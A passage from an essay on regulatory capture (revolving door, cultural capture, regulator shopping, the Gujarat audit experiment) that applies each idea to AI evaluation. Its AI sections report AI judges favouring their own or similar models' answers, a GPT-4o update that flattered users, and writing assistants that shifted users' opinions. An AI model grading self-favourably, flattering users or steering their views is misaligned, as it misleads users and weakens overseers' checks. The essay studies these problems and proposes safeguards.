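The conditional ban always beats the blanket ban, because it stops capture equally well and lets half the officials use their expertise. But when expertise is worth 3, the public is better off tolerating some capture. The ranking also depends on the cost of public money. At 30 cents per $1, the figure Laffont and Tirole mention for the United States, rewarding officials is best in both columns, but many agencies can't pay such rewards.

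A conditional ban also works only if it is clear whether a report favors the firm. It would be hard to apply to a prosecutor, since people can disagree about whether a fine was harsh. De Chiara and Schwarz found that such a ban can give a firm a reason to neglect safety, because the firm can hire only officials who have found something wrong. The ban has to cover the whole industry and its consultants, or firms will take turns hiring one another's regulators.

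### Leniency toward later employers

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann studied about 1.02 million US patent applications decided between 2001 and 2016 and identified examiners who later joined law firms that file such applications. They compared each examiner's decisions on her later employer's applications with her decisions on other firms' applications. Examiners were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to approve applications from a firm that later hired them, against an average grant rate of 63 percent.

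The patents examiners granted to their later employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations, which suggests that they were of lower quality and that examiners weren't simply joining firms that filed good applications. The patent office also assigns applications more or less at random within each technical specialty, so examiners couldn't pick the easy ones. The leniency extended to other firms in the later employer's ZIP code, where an examiner might also have hoped to work, and it was weaker in years when firms were hiring few examiners. Together these results make a strong case that the hope of a job affected decisions, though they don't show that anyone made a deal.

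Credit analysts show a similar but smaller bias. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies for firms they had rated, and compared their ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same firms. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they moved, but not those of other firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

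### Toughness and skill

Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found that banks also reward accuracy. She followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's who issued 24,406 ratings of securities backed by loans and similar assets between 2000 and 2009. She measured accuracy by how far a separate team at Moody's later corrected each rating. An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products was 5.5 percentage points more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank, a relative increase of 78 percent.

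Good analysts might have been accurate anyway, so Kempf examined how the same analyst's accuracy changed when bank jobs became easier to get, for instance because banks were hiring more. A one standard deviation rise in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by 38 to 44 percent.

But she also found some favoritism. Although optimistic analysts were no more likely to get a bank job in general, an analyst who was optimistic about one bank's deals was more likely to join that bank. ProMarket also reports that analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities got worse in their last year at Moody's, which fits what Cornaggia and colleagues found.

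SEC lawyers who later join private law firms appear to be tougher enforcers than their colleagues. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) examined 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent later joined private law firms, and in cases with monetary damages, they had won more than their colleagues. The difference was clearest for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. Compared with joining a firm in the middle of the range for such work, joining one at the 75th percentile was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood that the SEC charged the chief executive.

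On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, where they were close to senior officials, or joined firms with many former SEC staff, as we would expect if some firms were hiring for contacts. The study also covers only cases the SEC filed, so it would miss a lawyer who did a firm a favor by never bringing one. Michael Smallberg, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before cases reached that stage. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still called the research on the SEC inconclusive.

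Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected 34,064 career histories of bank regulators from a professional networking site for *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. They found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should have left if banks mainly rewarded leniency. They think this fits "regulatory schooling", in which people learn complicated rules at an agency and then sell that knowledge. They call their evidence "admittedly naïve", since it compares states and years and can't show whether one examiner went easy on one bank.

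### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. Suppose an ordinary official imposes fines averaging 100. An ambitious one handles 20 cases, fining 19 firms 110 each and her future employer 50, for an average of 107. A study that compares officials with one another will correctly find her tougher than her colleague, while a study that compares her own cases will correctly find that she fined her future employer less than half as much as the other firms.

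The employers also wanted different things. The law firms in the patent study filed the applications, so a lenient examiner helped them directly. The firms that hired SEC lawyers defended other companies, so they didn't pay the fines, and tough enforcement may even have brought them more clients.

The effect of the revolving door also depends on whether officials can show skill without being strict. An SEC lawyer shows skill by winning cases. In an article for the Cato Institute, Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that a patent examiner can write an expert analysis of an application's weaknesses and then grant the patent anyway.

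Another possible reason, based on De Chiara and Schwarz's model, is how often firms and regulators meet. At least six law firms each filed more than 10,000 patent applications over the period that Tabakovic and Wollmann studied. Latham & Watkins, a large law firm that hired from the SEC, appears as a defender only six times in the sample of SEC cases. That sample leaves out most of the SEC's work, so the true gap is smaller, but a patent firm still has far more chances to show examiners how it treats those who favor it.

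### Making officials wait

Governments seldom ban these moves outright and more often impose a cooling-off period. One US rule bars certain bank regulators for one year from taking pay from a bank they supervised (Lucca and colleagues, quoted in Cochrane 2014). Former SEC staff may never represent clients on matters they worked on substantially, and for two years they must tell the agency when they represent anyone before it. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* describes a one-year ban on former senior officials appearing before the SEC. The ban applied to Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement, when he joined a law firm, but he could still advise the firm's clients behind the scenes.

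None of the studies above tests whether such rules make officials less lenient. De Chiara and Schwarz's theory gives some reason to doubt that rules applying to all officials alike would do so. Suppose the usual industry salary is 100, a firm offers lenient officials 110, and hiding evidence costs an official 2. If a delay makes any industry job worth a fifth less to her, the two jobs are worth 80 and 88. Leniency still gains her 8, which is more than the 2 it costs her, so she hides the evidence. If only officials who favored the firm have to wait, leniency gets her a job worth 88 instead of 100, so she reports honestly.

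The drawbacks of restrictions are somewhat better documented. Kempf's results imply that a broad ban would weaken analysts' reason to do good work, and that a ban limited to firms an analyst recently rated would do less damage. Agencies already have trouble keeping staff. About 88 percent of bank regulators who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later.

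### People who evaluate AI systems

People who test AI systems move between AI companies, non-profit evaluators and government institutes. Paul Christiano, for example, worked at OpenAI, founded a non-profit whose evaluation team became METR, an independent evaluator, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Such a career doesn't show bias, and the only evidence above on moves into an agency comes from a smaller sample in the SEC study, where lawyers who had come from private firms were neither softer nor tougher than the rest.

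Outside evaluators may also want to keep their access to a company's systems, which is a more immediate concern than a future job because without access they may have little to publish. Access could work much like the visible job offer in De Chiara and Schwarz's model. If a company invites back lenient evaluators and drops a harsh one, the others can see this without the company saying anything. The few companies that build the most powerful systems release new ones often, so they have many chances to build a reputation for rewarding leniency.

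The evidence on analysts and SEC lawyers suggests that this needn't happen. A company that wants to find faults before its customers do has good reason to invite and hire the evaluators who find them. That reason is strongest when a missed fault will come to light, as a bad credit rating eventually does. It is weaker when a danger may never become apparent or would mainly hurt people who aren't customers.

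A blanket ban on company jobs would make it hard to recruit evaluators in a field with few experts. A narrower rule could make evaluators wait only if they cleared a system, but it would penalize many who cleared one correctly, and others could report trivial faults to avoid the wait. De Chiara and Schwarz suggest restricting patent examiners only when a patent they granted later receives few citations. An institute could similarly impose the wait only if a second team, testing the same system, found a serious fault that the first should have caught. A similar precaution for access to systems is to let someone other than the company decide who tests the next one.

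### An AI judge that the developer can replace

An AI system can't hire anyone, and an AI judge has no salary or next job, so there can't be a literal revolving door between them. The nearest equivalent is for a developer to keep the judges whose verdicts it likes and replace the others. If the developer does this often enough, it could end up with lenient judges, even if none of them tried to please it.

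The analogy between patent examiners and AI judges is limited. An examiner who hopes for a job changes her decisions in advance, but selecting an AI judge doesn't change how it behaves unless the developer also trains it on which verdicts met with approval. The source of the reward also differs. A law firm rewards the examiner who grants its patents, whereas the developer chooses the AI judge, and the system being tested provides no reward.

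The system can still affect the choice by accident. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and half of the wrong ones are convincing enough to fool the developer's staff. A strict judge rejects the 50 obviously wrong answers, 40 of the convincing wrong ones and 20 good ones. A lenient judge rejects the 50 obviously wrong answers and 10 good ones.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
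| Answers rejected | 110 | 60 |
| Rejections that are really correct | 90 (82%) | 50 (83%) |
| Rejections that look correct to the staff | 50 (45%) | 50 (83%) |

The strict judge is about as reliable as the lenient one and catches nearly twice as many errors. But because the system's errors are convincing, more than half of the strict judge's rejections look like mistakes to the staff, and they replace it.

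A cooling-off period would not help here. The developer could instead choose judges by how well they grade answers already known to be right or wrong, including wrong answers that seem plausible. People who aren't responsible for the release date could make that choice. The developer can also keep the judges it rejected and run them again on the same answers, which an agency can't do with an official who has left.

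## Cultural capture: adopting the outlook of the regulated

An official who doesn't want to work for a bank may still come to see banking as bankers do. She meets them every week, she may have gone to the same universities, and she usually hears their explanation of a problem before anyone else's. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak calls the result cultural capture. He argues that an industry can get the policies it wants this way without paying or hiring anyone, and that cultural capture probably helped American banks in the two decades before the crisis of 2007–2009.

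### Identity, status and relationships

Kwak describes three channels, one of which is group identity. People trust members of their own group more, even when the group means very little. In experiments that sorted strangers into groups at random, participants gave more money to members of their own group. In another study, Swiss officer trainees trusted people from their own platoon more than people from other platoons, although the platoons had been assigned at random. A bank regulator may similarly feel that she and the bankers are on the same side. In 2010, when staff from the new federal bureau for consumer protection visited a large bank, an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the bank's regular regulator.

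Status can influence people even without a sense of kinship, because they defer to those they look up to. Kwak cites a society in which people listen to great turtle hunters on public affairs, although hunting turtles doesn't teach them how to govern. Before the financial crisis, bankers had money and glamour, and several Nobel prize winners supported their view of markets. At a Senate hearing in November 2014, Senator Sherrod Brown quoted a Federal Reserve supervisor's remark that a bank earning $4 billion to $5 billion a quarter is "very hard to challenge".

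The remaining channel is personal relationships, which make it harder for regulators to act against people they see regularly. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues directly behind her, who could watch her work, but only if their shifts overlapped a good deal. Regulators see much more of the industry than of its critics. In early 2011 the head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, estimated that over 90 percent of 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations.

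All three channels depend on who is speaking, but an argument is equally good whoever makes it. Suppose a bank's lawyer tells a regulator that a new rule will make mortgages more expensive. A regulator who believes her because they went to the same law school might doubt the same claim from a consumer group. The distinction between speaker and argument isn't perfectly clean, because it is reasonable to give an engineer's opinion extra weight on bridges, though not on taxes.

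Kwak also thinks that cultural capture lasts longer than bribery. An official who sells her decisions would switch sides for a better offer, but one who has adopted the industry's outlook would not, and she may not know where her opinions came from.

### When the industry is right

In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. While the case was in the courts, Citibank's main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest. Under that rule, only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, applied to the fees. Twenty-five states supported Smiley and fifteen supported Citibank. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for Citibank.

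The regulator seems to have gone out of its way to help a bank it supervised. But the bank's side had a respectable argument that a bank free to charge late payers doesn't have to raise interest rates for everyone else. An official who accepted this argument after working through the figures would write the same memo and recommend the same rule as one who accepted it because she trusts the bankers she has lunch with.

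Kwak admits that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) recalls that the hard part of developing the idea was distinguishing it from plain ideology. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) adds that the data hardly exist, since nobody records how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

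In principle, an experiment could tell the two officials apart by keeping the argument the same and changing its source. Suppose 200 examiners read the same request. Half believe it comes from a bank they supervise, and 70 percent of them approve it. The other half believe it comes from a bank they have never dealt with, and 50 percent of them approve it. The source then accounts for the difference of 20 percentage points. That difference might not be favoritism, because an examiner may know from experience that her own bank is careful. We would also have to check whether approvals for familiar banks went wrong more often. Kwak doubts that such experiments are practical in regulation.

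An agency can also share an industry's outlook without anyone changing their mind, if the government chooses experts who already hold views that suit the industry. Lancieri and Zingales call this the "Chomsky effect", after Noam Chomsky, who told a BBC interviewer that he wasn't accusing the interviewer of censoring himself, but that a man with different beliefs would not have had his job.

### What Dutch supervisors said about themselves

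The most direct attempt to measure the identity channel is a survey of Dutch financial supervisors. Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, analyzed answers from 254 people at the central bank and the financial markets authority. The supervisors rated their agreement with statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult", and rated their own work as they thought their boss would rate it.

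Supervisors who had worked longer in the industry identified with it somewhat more. Among supervisors equally attached to their own profession, those who identified more with the industry reported worse performance, by 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of identification. The unadjusted correlation was only −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The two figures differ because supervisors who identified with the industry also tended to identify with their profession, and supervisors who identified with their profession reported better work.

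A strong professional identity seems to offset the effect almost completely. The loss in performance is about 0.37 among supervisors one standard deviation below the average in professional identity and about 0.03 among those one standard deviation above it. Veltrop and de Haan therefore recommend training and professional associations that would make supervisors think of themselves as supervisors first.

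They also say that supervisors who came from the industry are more lenient, but the survey didn't measure leniency. A supervisor might expect a poor rating for missing deadlines rather than for being lenient. If her boss likes bankers as much as she does, leniency could earn her a good rating, so the survey would miss an agency in which everybody had adopted the industry's outlook. The self-ratings also correlated only weakly (0.17) with the supervisors' formal yearly evaluations. The survey is decent evidence that supervisors with experience in an industry tend to identify with it, but poor evidence that this changes how they treat banks.

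### The Beim report and the Segarra recordings

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, commissioned David Beim of Columbia Business School to examine how it supervised banks. According to Common Dreams (2014), Beim's report described groupthink, managers who watered down findings through layers of vetting, and examiners afraid to contradict their superiors. Several people told him that supervisors had been too deferential to banks. CU Times (2014) quotes one supervisor from a footnote in the report: "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the [regulatory] capture set in."

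The report is valuable because insiders are seldom this candid about their own agency. But Beim asked them about supervision just after a disaster, when everyone knew which warnings had mattered. Interviews also can't show how the New York Fed would have treated the banks if its staff had been less deferential. Much of what he described was fear of superiors, which would silence an examiner even if she disliked bankers.

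Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner who worked on Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded meetings there. After she lost her job, she claimed that the Fed had fired her for following Beim's recommendations and had not followed them itself. Journalists published extracts from her recordings in 2014 and argued that the Fed's culture had not changed, which the New York Fed strongly denied.

Part of the dispute concerned a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander. A senior Fed supervisor had called the deal "legal but shady" in 2012. At the Senate hearing, Dudley defended the decision to let it go ahead, saying that the Fed's lawyers had found it legal, that the banks had disclosed it and that the Bank of Spain had no objection. The Fed had also made Goldman correct the impression that the Fed had approved the deal.

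The recordings are a more reliable record of what the supervisors said than anyone's memory, but they don't show why the supervisors acted as they did. The supervisor who called the deal shady had not adopted the bank's view of it. He may have thought he had no power to stop it, or he may not have wanted to confront people he saw every day. The extracts also come from a few meetings that Segarra chose to record, and journalists chose which parts to publish. To show that closeness to Goldman mattered, we would want to know how examiners handled a similar deal at a bank they hardly knew.

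### Influence that nobody planned

Carpenter and Moss's test of intent is hard to apply to cultural capture. Sometimes the intent is plain, as when AT&T sent the Federal Communications Commission 1,530 cupcakes in December 2010, while the commission was writing rules on internet traffic. But a regulator's daughter may make friends with a banker's son without anyone planning it, and the regulator may never notice that the friendship has affected her judgment. Kwak concedes that cultural capture is therefore not always capture in the strict sense. In his view, an industry can use it deliberately to capture a regulator, and it can also affect which of several defensible policies the regulator chooses.

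Carpenter and Moss, who edited the book in which Kwak's chapter appears, complain that observers draw conclusions about agencies "and their cultures" without looking carefully at the evidence. The law professor David Freeman Engstrom goes further in *Corralling Capture*, saying that capture without material rewards begins to look like the marketplace of ideas, where some ideas win and others don't. The term "capture" would mean very little if it applied to every regulator whom an industry convinces.

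His objection is hard to answer in the Smiley case, where the bank's argument might have won on its merits. It is weaker when an argument succeeds only because a rich or familiar person makes it, since ideas in a marketplace of ideas are supposed to win on their merits. Much of bank supervision consists of small decisions that few outsiders see, such as whether to bring an enforcement case, and Engstrom also thinks we should worry more about capture in these decisions than in the writing of public rules.

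*Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a review of 39 studies, defines cultural capture as social and psychological processes that "bias regulators' beliefs and behaviors" toward those of the firms and push other views aside. In established democracies, according to the review, the threat of capture usually comes more from social processes like these than from bribery. The definition doesn't mention intent, but a researcher who uses it still has to show bias, which means ruling out the possibility that the firms were right. The review also lists 33 kinds of behavior to look for.

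An agency that hears only from bankers should invite other people too, whether or not the bankers planned to be its only source. AI systems may not intend anything, so a definition of capture that leaves out intent is safer to use for them.

### AI judges that favor similar models

An AI judge can share an outlook with the system it grades, even without social ties to it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that AI judges scored their own writing above writing that people considered equally good. The judges could often recognize their own work without a label, and the better they recognized it, the more they favored it. Hiding the author's name is therefore a weaker safeguard with AI judges than it might seem.

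Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended the finding from identical models to similar ones. They measured how much more often two models made the same mistakes than their accuracy alone would predict. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them in this way, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. The researchers also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

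Suppose a system and its judge each get 20 questions out of 100 wrong, and the judge can spot errors only on questions it gets right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about 4 questions, and the judge can catch the system's other 16 or so errors. If they are both wrong on 15, the judge can catch only 5, even though it is just as accurate as before.

A judge that prefers its own answers may be right to do so, like the official who has worked through the figures. Researchers can test whether the preference is justified, which Kwak thought impractical for regulators, because they can use questions with known answers. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics, factual questions and programming in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified, because those answers were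 better. But the judges also tended to favor their own answers when these were wrong, and in such cases the stronger models showed more bias. Making a judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this harmful bias. All of these experiments used models that newer ones have replaced, so the size of the bias in today's judges is uncertain.

There is also some evidence of a status effect. Guiming Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, found that adding fake references to an answer could make AI judges prefer it, although the references only made the answer look authoritative and did not improve it.

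### Attachment and writing assistants

People can form something like a relationship with an AI system. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from its chatbot. Many users protested, some of them as if they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored access for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from the chatbot in February 2026, and users protested again.

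The power to retire a system is one of the strongest that an overseer has, and in this case users' attachment seems to have delayed the retirement. But the protests don't show that a professional tester would be lenient toward a model she liked. These users were customers with no duty to judge the model impartially, and OpenAI may simply have wanted to keep their subscriptions.

Users' feelings can also affect training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users too much. The company later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that this had probably contributed to the problem.

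A writing assistant can shift its user's outlook without friendship or open argument. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favoring one side. Their essays leaned toward that side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterward. In later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift.

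The researchers deliberately built these assistants to be one-sided, and the participants had little at stake. Still, a tester who drafts her report with help from the system she is testing takes a similar risk. She could avoid most of it by writing down her verdict before she opens the assistant.

### Evaluators stationed inside AI companies

Large American banks have examiners from their regulator working on site. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to a similar arrangement, with third-party evaluators embedded in the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. As of early October, it was too soon to judge how independent these evaluators would be.

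Evaluators inside a company could see failed tests and internal arguments that never reach a published report, but they would also be exposed to all three of Kwak's channels. He expects cultural capture to matter most where regulators resemble the people they regulate and know them socially, where the industry has high status and an admirable purpose, and where the questions are technically difficult. AI companies fit this description at least as well as banks do. An evaluator may have trained with the staff she checks, and may share their hope that AI will cure diseases or their fear that a less careful company will build powerful AI first.

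The evaluators would also be in a weaker position than bank examiners, who have legal authority. A company that invited evaluators in can presumably ask them to leave, unless a contract or statute prevents it.

The New York Fed's changes after the Beim report suggest some precautions. Dudley testified that the New York Fed now required examination teams to spend more time at its headquarters. A committee from across the Federal Reserve made the important decisions about the largest banks, and only 3 of its 16 members came from the New York Fed. Embedded evaluators could likewise collect evidence and send it to outside colleagues, who would reach a verdict without having met the company's staff. These colleagues would understand the company less well, so they would need a way to question the embedded evaluators.

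### Rotation and appointed dissenters

The New York Fed also requires examiners to move to another institution after three to five years. Rotation interrupts friendships, but it does little about identity or status, because an examiner who changes banks still spends her days among bankers. If capture sets in within three weeks, as one supervisor told Beim's team, rotation would also come far too late.

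Veltrop and de Haan say their results don't support rotating supervisors between banks, because supervisors' identification with the industry did not depend on how long they had worked at the agency. However, their regression shows a small positive link between the two, with a coefficient of 0.14. This slightly favors rotation but doesn't test it, because a supervisor may spend ten years at an agency and only two with any one bank.

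Dudley also described a practice that loses less knowledge than rotation, in which examiners assigned to different banks review the same issue across all of them. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could do the same by running one test at both companies and comparing their interpretations of the results. Rotation makes less sense for AI judges. A judge normally starts each grading job with no memory of the last one, so it doesn't form relationships that rotation would break up. Replacing it with a model from another developer helps only if the new judge makes different mistakes.

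Among other remedies, Kwak suggests appointing devil's advocates to argue against whatever the agency is inclined to do. He cites an experiment in which people playing plaintiffs and defendants had to list the weaknesses in their own case. This removed their bias toward their own side and made it easier for them to settle. But an agency can hear a dissenting view without changing its policy. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalization was making the system less stable. A vice chair of the Fed and a former Treasury secretary criticized him strongly, and the Fed's policy stayed the same.

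OpenAI had a similar experience with an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Some of its expert testers said beforehand that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released the update because its measurements and user trials looked good. An appointed dissenter might have done better than the testers if OpenAI had been required to answer her objection with evidence before the release.

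AI judges make it practical to seek dissent on every answer. In the earlier example, the system gets 20 answers out of 100 wrong, and the similar judge catches 5 of those errors and passes the other 95 answers, including 15 errors. If a second judge, told to look for reasons to reject, flags 12 of those 15 errors and 20 good answers, people have 32 answers to check instead of 95 and find most of the remaining errors. If the second judge is a copy of the first, it might flag the same 20 good answers but only 3 of the errors.

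## Regulator shopping and competition among overseers

A second overseer catches what the first one misses only if the regulated party has to satisfy both. If the party can choose between them, the second overseer may give it another chance to pass.

Regulator shopping occurs when a regulated party chooses the overseer it expects to treat it most leniently. For example, a driver whose car fails an emissions test at one garage might take it to another with looser standards. Neither garage has changed its standards at this point, but if enough drivers do the same, the strict garage loses customers and has a reason to relax its own. Choosing among overseers who already differ and competition among overseers for business can each weaken oversight as much as corrosive capture does, but they call for different remedies.

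### How choice alone raises the pass rate

Suppose five overseers each approve 10 percent of unsafe products, and their mistakes are unrelated. A firm needs approval from only one of them and can keep trying. The probability that all five reject an unsafe product is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so it gets through 41 percent of the time. This happens without any overseer lowering its standards, and the firm doesn't need to know which one is the most lenient.

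Choosing among scores has a similar effect. Suppose a product's true quality is 60, and three raters each give it an unbiased score with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the three scores exceeds the true quality on average by

3/(2√π) ≈ 0.85 standard deviations,

so a firm that publishes only its best score will report about 68.5. If the pass mark is 70, a single rating passes this product 16 percent of the time and the best of three passes it 40 percent of the time.

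A buyer who knew that the firm had paid for three ratings could subtract 8.5 from the published one, and a buyer who saw all three could average them. The firm therefore gains mainly by hiding the scores it didn't use, so requiring it to disclose every rating it commissioned would remove most of the advantage. Disclosure would help much less when raters inflate their scores to win customers, because all three scores would be too high.

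### Banks that can change regulators

American banks choose their regulator when they choose what kind of bank to be. In 2007 Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, moved under the Office of Thrift Supervision by becoming a thrift, a type of savings bank that specializes in home loans. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) summarizes the reasons that the official inquiry into the financial crisis gave for the move. One of Countrywide's previous regulators had begun to examine its property appraisals more closely, and another, the Federal Reserve, had criticized option ARMs, mortgages that let borrowers choose how much to pay each month.

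The Office of Thrift Supervision also oversaw Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift that failed in 2008. Congressional investigators blamed the failure largely on delayed action by regulators who disagreed with one another. Lenient oversight plausibly mattered in these cases, but they don't show how much. Countrywide, for example, had already made many of its bad loans when it switched regulators late in the housing boom.

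A bank that wants to take risks may seek out a lenient regulator, so comparing the banks under each regulator wouldn't show which regulator is more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by studying banks that couldn't choose their examiner. After a 1994 law, federal and state examiners alternated in examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ended in a rating from 1, the best, to 5. The schedule didn't depend on a bank's condition, so federal examiners had no particular reason to arrive when a bank was doing badly.

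Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners issued 62 percent of bank rating downgrades and state examiners issued the rest. The federal share was 69 percent for downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners issued most of the upgrades, so a typical bank's rating got worse after a federal visit and partly recovered after the next state visit. Banks also reported more overdue loans, more capital and lower profits under federal supervision, but their lending grew at the same rate under both.

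This gap suggests how much a bank could gain by always having the examiner it preferred. The damage done by the leniency is harder to estimate. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and banks whose federal and state ratings had differed more were more likely to get into serious trouble later. But state examiners were also most lenient where unemployment was high, and a bad local economy can make banks fail under any regulator. The version published in 2014 claims only that inconsistency "may adversely impact" the effectiveness of regulation.

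Local unemployment explained more of the states' leniency than any other factor in the study, and states that spent less on training were also more lenient. The gap is better established than its causes. According to a 2012 draft, industry capture could explain some of the differences between states, but the 2013 manuscript reported no support for corruption or the revolving door as explanations.

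State regulators charge larger banks higher fees, and the gap between federal and state ratings was about 30 percent wider for a bank one standard deviation larger than average. State regulators may have feared that the banks paying the highest fees would switch to another regulator. But large banks also employ more local people and are harder to examine, and these explanations fit the result equally well.

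### Do credit raters become lenient when they compete?

Companies that issue bonds usually pay a rating agency to judge how likely they are to repay. Investors want accurate ratings, but issuers want high ones because they lower borrowing costs. For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

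In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared industries in which Fitch's market share grew by different amounts. Where Fitch gained more ground, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at explaining bond prices and predicting default. In industries where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share.

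Picking among raters can't easily explain this, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly every bond that Fitch rated. Becker and Milbourn suggest that agencies protect their reputations for the sake of future profits, and that competition weakened this incentive by reducing those profits. They also found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default as well as ever in the industries where Fitch had grown, which counts against the explanation that default was simply hard to predict there.

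The finding is disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. This is more direct evidence against the claim that ratings rose than against the claim that they became less informative. For government debt, the effect seems to depend on the competitor. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that ratings from Moody's and S&P were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did.

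Strobl and Xia (2011) examine the conflict of interest more directly. Their study, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers seemed to have more business at stake. Overall, the evidence on ratings supports a worry about who pays the overseer better than it supports a general rule that competition makes overseers lenient.

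### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on who should hire an auditor comes from the pollution experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, the system had safeguards. For example, an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports.

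Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently reported some measurements they hadn't taken.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo and colleagues took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and assigned about half of them at random to a new system with four parts:

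1. A lottery, not the factory, chose the auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the backchecks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

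Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of those factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. The auditors had reported 73 percent of readings as between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but only 19 percent of the engineers' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance.

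The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution where the lottery had assigned it than where the factory had hired it, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result. The new system didn't end false reporting, since auditors still placed 39 percent of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the backchecks.

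Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, which fits with the regulator saving its harshest penalties for extreme violators. These penalties included cutting off water or electricity, which had happened to about a tenth of the factories at least once in the year before the experiment. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference in average pollution. Without their extreme readings, the difference falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

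The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the timing of that change was not randomized. The parts also seem to depend on one another. A lottery without adequate fees would still leave auditors unable to afford the measurements, and a factory could offer a bribe to an auditor who did not fear a backcheck. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable despite the backchecks.

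### When several overseers help

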